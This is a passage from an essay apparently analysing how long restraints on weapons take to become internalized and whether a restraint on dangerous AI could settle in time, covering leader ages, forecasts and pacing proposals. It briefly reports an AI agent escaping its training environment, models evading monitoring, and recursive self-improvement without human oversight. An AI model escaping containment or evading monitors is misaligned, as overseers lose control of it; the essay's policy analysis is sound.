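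In a more recent survey, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans thought a nuclear war likely within ten years, and that 65 per cent were concerned about living through one, compared with 69 per cent in March 2022. Fear of fallout in the 1950s helped build the restraint, and fear of nuclear war could renew it among people who remember neither Hiroshima nor the Cold War. But the Iran experiments suggest that fear for one's own side can also make a nuclear strike seem acceptable, and fear helped end the American restraint on torture after 2001.

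## New leaders and new generations of leaders

Most restraints between states depend on a small number of people: leaders, and the ministers, officials and officers who advise them or carry out their orders. A change among these people can matter more than a change of mind among millions of voters. Offices change hands every few years, but the people who fill them may come from the same generation for decades. A president who is two years younger than the last one probably grew up with much the same ideas about weapons.

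### How long a new generation takes to reach office

Suppose that leaders' ages are spread evenly between 45 and 65, and that a war turns people who are 18 or younger at the time against some weapon. For 27 years none of them is old enough to hold office. Then the oldest turn 45, and the group's share of offices grows by five percentage points a year until, after 47 years, it holds all of them. After *t* years, for any *t* between 27 and 47, the percentage of leaders who were 18 or younger at the time of the war is

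100 × (*t* − 27)/20

The earlier calculation for whole populations assumed that 30 per cent of older people and 90 per cent of younger people accept a restraint. If the same percentages apply to leaders, acceptance among them passes 50 per cent after about 34 years and 80 per cent after about 44, compared with 21 and 52 years for the population. Change starts later among leaders because people take high office well after they turn 18, but it finishes sooner because leaders retire before they die.

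Real leaders are older than these imaginary ones. *Who Rules the World?*, by Gerring, Oncel and colleagues, collected the biographies of 38,085 members of the political elite in 145 countries between 2010 and 2013. The last column of the table shows how long an 18-year-old would take to reach the average age for each office. By then, roughly half of the people in that office would have been 18 or younger at the formative event.

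| Office | Average age | Average years in post so far | Years for an 18-year-old to reach the average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one or two leaders | 61 | 6.9 | 43 |
| Next ten most powerful people | 59 | 5.9 | 41 |
| Cabinet ministers | 56 | 4.2 | 38 |
| Members of parliament | 54 | 4.9 | 36 |

National leaders may now be slightly older still. Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026) finds that the median age of 186 national leaders was 63 in June, which is 45 years past the age of 18. Seventeen of the leaders were about 80 or older, so a few people who were already adults at the time of the event would probably still be in power 62 years after it. In the five oldest nuclear powers, the first leader to have turned 18 after the bombing of Hiroshima took office between 40 and 57 years after it. The Soviet Union was the first to have such a leader, in 1985, and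 China was the last, in 2002.

Political upheaval can bring younger people to power, but it does not shorten the wait for a new generation of leaders by much. Nepal's prime minister, Balen Shah, took office at 35, after protests led by young people helped bring down the previous government. In *The Age of World Leaders*, Stockemer and Kolodziejczyk (2025) found that, among heads of government from 1945 to 2023, those who came to power after a coup were on average only seven years younger than the rest.

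The figures for time in post count only the years that people had served when Gerring and colleagues collected the data, and most of those people would have stayed on longer. The figures also over-represent long careers, because someone who holds an office for twenty years is much more likely to appear in a survey than someone who holds it for two. Even so, the typical office changes hands several times before a new generation fills it.

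### New members of an ageing Senate

The American elections of November 2026 brought in unusually many new legislators. Green and Hunter (2026) count 102 new House members and 21 new senators in *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*, which would be the Senate's largest intake since 1946. Other counts differ slightly, including ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026), which counts departing members.

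The new US Senate will be less than a year younger on average than the outgoing one was at its start, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate's Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). A few newcomers are in their thirties and forties. But about four-fifths of the senators are staying, and they are now two years older than when the last Senate began, which offsets much of the newcomers' effect on the average.

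The median age in the US House has fallen slowly. Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* reports that it went from 58.4 years in the Congress that began in 2017 to 57.5 in the one that began in 2025, after four elections. Members of Congress also tend to stay for a long time. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Careers* puts average service in January 2023 at 8.5 years in the House and 11.2 in the Senate, compared with an average of 4.9 years for members of parliament worldwide.

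### Choosing leaders who already hold the norm

A country does not have to wait for its young people to grow up if some people old enough to hold office already hold the norm, because a leader can appoint them. President Kennedy did this in 1961 when he appointed McNamara and Rusk, whether or not he chose them for their views on nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union changed its leaders more thoroughly in the 1980s. Three elderly leaders, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died in office within 28 months. In March 1985 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. That summer he replaced Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister for 28 years, with Eduard Shevardnadze, a regional party leader with almost no diplomatic experience. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment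 to dismiss the defence minister and other senior officers.

Gorbachev and his advisers called their foreign policy "new thinking". They held that a country could not make itself safe by making its rivals less safe, and that the Soviet Union should let its allies choose their own political systems. Letting allies choose was a new restraint, because earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks to crush reform in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Its first hard test came in 1989, four years after Gorbachev's appointment, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet army did not intervene.

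Scholars disagree about how much of this came from new ideas. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), attribute it mostly to material decline. The Soviet economy had been slowing for years, military spending was a heavy burden, and isolation from Western companies and technology was becoming more costly. They also argue that many conservatives in the party and the army accepted the need to cut back. The historian Robert English replied that a different leader could have responded to the same economic trouble with repression at home and continued confrontation abroad.

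Both explanations have some merit. Economic decline gave Soviet leaders good reason to want savings, and it helps to explain why the Politburo was ready for a younger man. But growth had also been slow under Andropov and Chernenko, and neither gave up the right to intervene in Eastern Europe that Soviet leaders claimed. Gorbachev's selection better explains why the Soviet Union gave up that claim, but the leaders and the economy changed together, so this single case cannot settle the matter.

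These men's generation also mattered. English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) traces much of the new thinking to people who were young during the thaw after Stalin's death. Gorbachev was 24 when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956, and he came to power 29 years later. Selection therefore took four years to produce a result only because there were already suitable people to select, and that group had taken decades to form.

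Selection is also unreliable and easy to reverse. Gorbachev promoted the defence minister and the KGB chief who joined the failed coup against him in August 1991. Vladimir Putin, who launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, was born 21 years after Gorbachev.

### Training a profession

Finnemore and Sikkink treat professional training as one of the main routes to internalization. A profession can teach a restraint to everyone who joins it, whatever they grew up believing, but its trainees still have to rise to senior posts. If officers join at 22 and become generals at 50, a rule first taught to cadets this year will take 28 years to reach the top of the army, about as long as the first politicians of a new generation take to reach office. Teaching the rule to officers at staff college, at about 37, would cut the wait to 13 years. In a young profession such as AI development,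 people may rise faster because they have fewer seniors above them.

Few political leaders have been soldiers. In the data that Gerring and colleagues collected, 9 per cent of top leaders and 2 per cent of cabinet ministers had a military career behind them. This gives some support to Kutz's worry that the politicians who can overrule a well-trained army never had the same training. Military careers were rarer among leaders in democracies (about 1 per cent) than in autocracies (6 per cent).

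Top leaders have more in common in their education. Two-thirds had a first degree in law, economics, business or another social science, and 58 per cent had attended a university in Europe, North America, Australia or New Zealand. A restraint taught in law and economics faculties would therefore reach many more future leaders than one taught only in military academies. But a few lectures at age 20 are unlikely to have the same effect as a career in which colleagues enforce the rule every day.

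### Purge and defeat

Defeat in war can remove a whole elite at once. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the American-led occupation barred about 200,000 people from public life, most of them former officers. A new constitution renouncing war took effect in May 1947, less than two years after the surrender.

The authorities had lifted nearly all the purge's bans by the time the occupation ended in 1952. Nobusuke Kishi, who had been a minister in the government that attacked Pearl Harbor, became prime minister in 1957. He wanted to revise the clause that renounced war but could not get enough support. The clause constrained him even though he came from the old elite, which suggests that institutions and public opinion had come to matter more than who held office.

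Few governments would choose this route, and it is hardly available for restraints on nuclear weapons, because nobody could safely impose such a defeat on a nuclear power. Also, if deputies replace the officials who are purged, they will come from much the same generation and may share their predecessors' views.

### What years of experience do to people's views

East Germany adopted West Germany's political and economic system almost overnight in October 1990. East Germans had lived under communism for 45 years, while West Germans, whose earlier history was much the same, had not. Economists have compared the two groups to measure how quickly adults adapt to institutions they did not grow up with. These institutions are quite different from restraints on weapons, but we have better measurements of how people adapted to them than we have for any weapons restraint.

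*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a panel survey that asked Germans who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. The answers measure views about the role of the state, not support for democracy. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to provide this security. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question.

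If the gap kept closing at the same speed, it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification, or in one to two generations. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also looked only at people who had answered in both years, and found that the gap narrowed by about a third less among them than in the full sample. They concluded that a third of the convergence came from younger cohorts replacing older ones and two-thirds from people changing their views.

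Time spent under communism also seemed to matter. The gap between East and West Germans was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier.

The forecast was based on a steady pace of change, but the pace slowed. When the survey questions were repeated in 2017, the gap on most of them had narrowed very little since 2002, and nearly all of that narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. On security for the sick, the gap had narrowed by 1.5 points in 15 years to 9.8, and at that rate it would take another 98 years to close. People born in the 1990s to East German parents were still more likely than others to favour the state on some questions, although they had never lived under communism. The adults who were ready to change their minds seem to have done so early, and after that the change slowed to the pace of generational replacement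 or less.

Support for democracy also grows with experience. In *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015) used 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries to compare people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. They found that about 8.5 more years of democracy raised support as much as having a secondary rather than a primary education. They think people get used to any political system in this way, including a dictatorship, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*.

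In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (2023), Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues studied about 560,000 people in 110 countries. They found that support for democracy grew almost only among people whose democracy had performed well, with economic growth, peace, little corruption and decent public services. Years under a democracy that performed badly made no significant difference. They found no matching effect for autocracies, even successful ones. A country's experience of democracy before a person was born had no effect on that person's support, which makes it less likely that some older feature of the country explains the result.

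The effect was small. Ten more years of democracy raised support by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation. If views follow a bell curve and half of the people start out in favour, that adds less than two percentage points in a decade and about eight in fifty years. But people kept learning from experience throughout their lives, which counts against the idea that views settle for good in early adulthood and suggests that leaders can still learn a norm while in office.

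If the same condition applies to restraints, people must not only live with one for a long time but also see that it works. That is difficult with a restraint on a weapon, because when it succeeds nothing happens. Voters can see new roads and rising wages, but not a nuclear attack that a taboo prevented. Lithuania, for example, left the landmine treaty after 22 years because its government had come to believe that the ban made the country less safe.

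A new generation does not necessarily support democracy more than the last. *Democratic Deconsolidation Reconsidered* finds that support has recovered among young Europeans but declined broadly in Africa.

### Leaders who never learned the restraint

Quick turnover helps a restraint when the people in office reject it, but may weaken it when they have already internalized it, because their replacements may not have. Suppose ministers arrive with no view about a restraint and need two years in office to absorb it. If they leave at different times, a quarter of them will be learning at any moment when each stays for eight years, and half when each stays for four.

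Some leaders have had no chance to learn through politics. In the data from 2010 to 2013, about 6 per cent of top leaders had no earlier political experience. Older leaders can lack this experience too. Baturo and Elkink (2021) give the example of Donald Trump, who was 70 when he first entered the White House and had never held a political post. Radcliffe and Marriner (2026), in *How "wave babies" took over Congress*, call the incoming House members "unusually green" and expect many not to stay long, so some may leave before they have learned much from their colleagues.

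However, experienced leaders can also break restraints, and inexperience may not be the main danger. Dick Cheney had been defence secretary for almost four years before he became vice president, and he still supported the interrogation programme that broke the ban on torture. He knew the rule and thought the threat justified breaking it. Keeping experienced people in office would have protected the ban only if they had also believed in it.

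## The argument that restraint on AI will settle too late

Most past restraints took decades to settle, and some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human researchers within a year or two. If both timescales are right, a restraint on dangerous AI may come too late. The argument has four premises:

1. For a restraint on dangerous AI to last, the people able to build such AI must in the end internalize it.
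2. Internalization takes decades.
3. AI will reach the level at which the restraint matters within years.
4. Enforcement cannot hold in the meantime.

If all four premises are true, somebody will break the restraint before people take it for granted. The first is consistent with builders complying for years out of fear or self-interest, as long as they eventually internalize the rule. Under the fourth, such compliance will not last long enough. The second and third are about timing, and whether they are true depends on which restraint we mean.

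One candidate rule comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the leading AI company Anthropic, argues that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Only a few companies are close to being able to do this, so for now only their leaders and senior researchers, and the officials who could stop them, would have to internalize the rule.

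### How soon the restraint could matter

Some of the earliest dates forecast for advanced AI come from the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

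Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had therefore made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. Using several methods, they got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

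The methods agree fairly closely, but several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The group's forecasts have also shifted. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that full automation of coding would come about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that one member had moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's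 pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. Nine months after that first grading, the group judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasts that move by years within a year are a poor basis for a firm deadline, although the group's dates have been getting earlier since December 2025.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a less exact date in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They saw "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, or by about 2035. They also argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the amount of intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the amount done by people. Once the two are about equal, total research effort would rise sharply.

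MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People do not think or learn any faster, so it is as if technology had advanced at its usual speed while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

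A restraint on AI would have the same difficulty. The campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary had failed about 15 years after Hiroshima. If a restraint on AI took that long to settle while technology moved ten times faster, it would have to last through the equivalent of 150 years of technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI advisers could help people decide faster, but that human brains and institutional timetables would still limit the speed. They expect progress to speed up more in fields such as mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. AI research is closer to the first group, though it also needs large and expensive experiments.

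Governments might lose the ability to impose a restraint before anyone builds a dangerous system. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) examines how this could happen. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find and monitor, but running the finished model takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner has no way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

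Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. These include training a dangerous model, releasing one, and continuing to improve training methods. Six more, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them, would be difficult to reverse. He considers three of the five political obstacles reversible, including companies' lobbying and governments' refusal to allow inspections. So a government that changes its mind late could overcome much of the political resistance and still find restraint technically impossible.

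These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no date by which the option would be lost. He thinks there is no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know before they train a model what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early. His argument suggests that waiting is risky, but it cannot show that the time left is a matter of years.

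### The case for slower change

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a much slower timetable in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which they still count as "normal" technologies. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades because people and organisations need time to adapt.

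Kapoor and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Bommasani. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years.

They also question how close AI is to doing research unaided, because they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This does not contradict METR's estimate, because researchers who use AI may work twice as fast even if AI alone cannot produce an acceptable paper. The two groups disagree about how soon that gap will close, and a forecast of a superhuman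 researcher in 2027 requires it to close very quickly.

Slow adoption could leave time for a restraint if the danger comes from armies, banks and hospitals handing their decisions over to AI, because they may take decades to do so and a norm could develop along the way. But the danger from a company using AI to build better AI does not depend on the rest of society adopting anything first. Only the company has to change, and it has strong reasons to do so quickly. Kapoor and colleagues' view is therefore much less reassuring about recursive self-improvement than about most other uses of AI.

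Their view also lends some support to the second premise. If habits and institutions are slow to adapt to a new technology, they will probably be slow to absorb a new rule about it too. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want society to become better at withstanding the harm rather than rely on such a rule.

### Setting the clocks against the forecasts

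The table compares several of the clocks from earlier sections, each starting at the end of 2026, with three possible deadlines. The first is 2027, from the AI Futures Project's forecast, and the second is 2035, from MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade. Narayanan and Kapoor name no year, so the third is 2065, to represent change that takes several decades. "Yes" means the clock would stop by the deadline.

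| Clock | Years | Would stop in | By 2027? | By 2035? | By 2065? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines: first campaign to treaty | 5 | 2031 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons: first use to failure of the campaign to make use normal | 15 | 2041 | No | No | Yes |
| Slave trade: first British campaign to Parliament's ban | 20 | 2046 | No | No | Yes |
| Leaders (calculated): formative event to 80% acceptance | 44 | 2070 | No | No | No |
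| Public (calculated): first new cohort turns 18 to 80% acceptance | 52 | 2078 | No | No | No |
| Women's suffrage: first organised demand to new constitutions that take it for granted | About 100 | About 2126 | No | No | No |

Counting could instead start in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Every date would then be three years earlier, but none of the answers would change.

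None of the intervals in the table is short enough to meet a 2027 deadline. Only the landmine treaty's would meet one of 2035, and five of the treaty's members have since left. The nuclear and slave-trade intervals would meet a 2065 deadline, but both end well short of internalization. The suffrage interval is the only one measured to the point when people took a norm for granted, and it is too long for all three deadlines.

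The historical record therefore supports the second premise, but it contains only three norms that people now largely take for granted. Legislatures and governments worldwide had to accept each of them. At present, far fewer people would have to accept a restraint on AI because, as Barnett points out, only a fairly small number of researchers can push AI forward. Many of them are also young, so the calculation for national leaders, who reach office at about 60, fits them poorly. And because dangerous AI is new, they may have few settled views for a restraint to overcome, like many Americans who first thought about nuclear weapons after 1945. A norm might take hold among such people in less than 20 years, but nobody has measured how long it took in a comparable group.

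However, the group may grow as training becomes cheaper and more companies and governments are able to build the same systems. These newcomers may not share the first builders' norms. Even if the present builders had fully internalized a restraint, it would then have to spread again to the newcomers.

The deadlines themselves also depend on how much restraint there is. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it estimates when the rule would start to matter if nobody held back. Suppose that dangerous AI is *D* years away on a given forecast, and that a restraint needs *T* years to settle. The restraint will be in time if development runs, on average, at no more than

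*D*/*T*

of the pace that the forecast assumes. For a restraint that takes 15 years, the limit is 60 per cent of the forecast pace if dangerous AI is nine years away, but about 7 per cent if it is one year away. For one that takes 44 years, the limits are about 20 and 2 per cent. A deadline of 2035 could thus be compatible with a moderate slowdown, if the restraint settles as fast as the early nuclear one did. A deadline of 2027 would require something close to a halt, which companies would have to keep up for years before anyone had got used to the rule.

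### A rule that keeps changing

A restraint can become a habit only if the rule stays the same, as the basic rule against using nuclear weapons has for decades. A rule about AI may have to change with each new model, so it could take longer to internalize than any of the past restraints.

A proposal that OpenAI published on 30 November 2026 shows the difficulty. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies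 complied, or what would happen to one that did not.

OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model reads a passage of *n* words and gives a probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to each word that actually comes next. Its average error, or loss, is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

and its perplexity is *e*<sup>L</sup>. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure means a better model. (In practice models predict fragments of words.) OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested in November that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI's behaviour to a set standard. They would then move on to the next limit.

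In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a company that kept to the limit would still have to stop there until its safeguards were ready. But he has a point when it comes to internalization, because engineers are unlikely to find it unthinkable to cross a line that they expect to cross next year with their employer's approval.

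Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

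Kaplan's second concern is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who think the limit would do some good, make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They argue that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so appear to be within the limit. Kaplan's third concern is that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions.

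He therefore also wants companies to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule that included these measures would be harder to get around than one based on loss alone, but it would be more complicated, and companies would probably have to revise it often as they learned how to measure each part. In less than two weeks, senior figures at two leading companies had proposed different ways to draw the line. Measurement may not get easier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

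OpenAI's limits would loosen over time, but the threshold on computing power in Barnett's plan would have to tighten, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. He cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need only 100 after about six years at the slower rate, or after less than two years at the faster rate, assuming the same chips and training time. The plan could therefore forbid a training run that was legal the year before. Barnett would restrict some research to slow these improvements, but people would then have to get used to that rule too.

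A more stable rule might specify a procedure instead of a number. Medical regulators keep approving new drugs, but the rule against selling untested ones stays the same, so people in the industry can get used to it. OpenAI's principle that companies must show adequate safeguards before each step could also stay the same while the thresholds changed. But companies would argue every time about what counts as adequate, and some would have a strong commercial reason to accept poor evidence. After 2001, American officials similarly kept the ban on torture but reinterpreted what it covered.

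Kaplan's rule against recursive self-improvement without human oversight could also keep the same wording for decades, but it might be hard to tell when someone had broken it, whereas a nuclear attack is an obvious breach of the restraint on nuclear weapons. A company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, while its staff check a little less of the work each month, without any single step shocking anyone.

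Such a restraint has had one early test under commercial pressure. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which the company was training it, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But one pause after an accident is not enough to tell whether the company's staff would think of stopping as the normal thing to do next time.

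## How restraint on AI might settle sooner, or hold until it does

Restraint on AI might not come too late, because people might not need decades to internalize it, or it might be enforceable until they do. Moral opinion sometimes shifts quickly, and for now only a few people have to accept this restraint. Developers can also give AI systems new norms much faster than a society can raise a new generation. In the meantime, governments might manage to enforce a pause for several years.

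### How fast stigma could spread

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a moral backlash against AI. He argued that people tend to treat harmful things as evil and shun anyone involved with them, and that they would soon have reasons to treat AI this way. He thought job losses would provoke anger within 5 to 20 years, and that sexual and violent uses of AI would add to it.

A backlash could restrain AI without any new law. Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too. Researchers are used to admiration, but their work would now shame their families and put off their friends. Most could earn a good living in cybersecurity or computer games instead. Miller thought this could slow AI more than regulation would.

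One critic replied that only a nearly universal stigma, as strong as the one against incest, would do much, since pornography carries a weaker stigma and is still a huge industry, and AI could earn far more. A weak stigma might even make things worse by leaving the decisions to people who don't mind working in secret. Miller answered that a pornographic film costs very little to make, while an AI company needs large investments, skilled staff and data centres, so stigma could stop it at more points. That is true of today's leading models, but will be less true if training keeps getting cheaper.

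The critic's standard may also be too strict. The Royal Navy began to suppress the slave trade when the stigma against it was far from universal. A restraint can work early if people in one country feel strongly about it and that country is powerful enough to make others comply.

### What the public thinks now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked in 2023 for a six-month pause, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security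 adviser. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist who also signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, the rule's wording could stay the same as AI changed.

In the Future of Life Institute's own poll (2025), 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of those people may have been unsure. The poll also found that most Americans expected someone to build superhuman AI. That expectation could slow a tipping process, because people who think others will go ahead anyway have less reason to hold back.

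A taboo needs moral conviction behind it as well as caution. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 working paper, examines how much opposition to AI is moral. Its first study found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 moralized AI about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food. The paper also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, 6 to 44 per cent opposed it outright. Most opponents gave answers that suggested moral conviction. They said they would object even if the use proved beneficial, however common it was, and that it was wrong everywhere. People who objected to one use tended to object to others, which suggests a general feeling about AI more than a judgement of each use.

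The researchers gave some participants a follow-up task 75 and 573 days later in which using AI could benefit them. Participants used AI 42 per cent less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moral opposition. Opposition that still predicts behaviour after a year and a half is probably not a passing mood. But fewer than half of Americans outright opposed even the least popular use of AI. The questions were also about using AI, and someone who refuses to use a chatbot may have no view on whether companies should build more powerful ones.

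Many people's judgements look more practical. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. How risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and accountable a use seemed predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in how acceptable people found it. The two results are compatible, since most people may weigh benefits against risks while a minority refuses to. If so, much of the public could come to accept an AI that was useful enough.

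Campaigners can influence whether people's objections are moral or practical. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments in which American adults read messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and practical arguments both persuaded them, but moral arguments made them see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, while practical arguments made them see it less that way. People who see an issue in moral terms tend to be less willing to compromise. That would help a restraint hold when people are tempted to break it, but it would also make it harder to agree on limits that loosen as safeguards improve, like those OpenAI has proposed.

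General unease about AI is much more common than moral opposition to it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans thought this in February 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 per cent thought so, and about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The polls worded the question slightly differently, but there is no sign of a cascade between them.

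Most people do not want a complete ban either. In June, 66 per cent of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards, while 21 per cent preferred a ban on more powerful systems, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a survey described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). People seem to oppose superintelligence more firmly than the research that leads to it.

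In Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, the norm of restraint on AI is still emerging, the stage at which the temperance campaign stalled. It has entrepreneurs, an organisation to work from and a sympathetic public, but it lacks the support of governments. To reach a tipping point, roughly a third of states would have to adopt it, including critical ones such as the United States. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, even though leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

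If the norm has to wait for a new generation, some signs are encouraging. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled, especially among young adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs, although Americans were using AI more. But someone who is 18 now will not reach the average age of a national leader until 2069, though they could be working for an AI company within five years.

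### A norm among the people who build AI

The leaders and senior researchers of a few companies might internalize a restraint faster than a whole society could, because a profession chooses its members and can expel those who break the rules.

AI development is not yet a profession in the way medicine is. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and a researcher whose employer objects to a project can take it to another company. Senior doctors teach medical students basic rules that the profession settled long ago, whereas senior people in AI are still arguing about what their rule should be.

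Rapid growth makes it harder to pass on a norm. Suppose that a company's staff doubles every *d* years, that nobody leaves, and that newcomers need *k* years among colleagues to absorb the restraint. The share of staff who have been there long enough is

2<sup>−*k*/*d*</sup>

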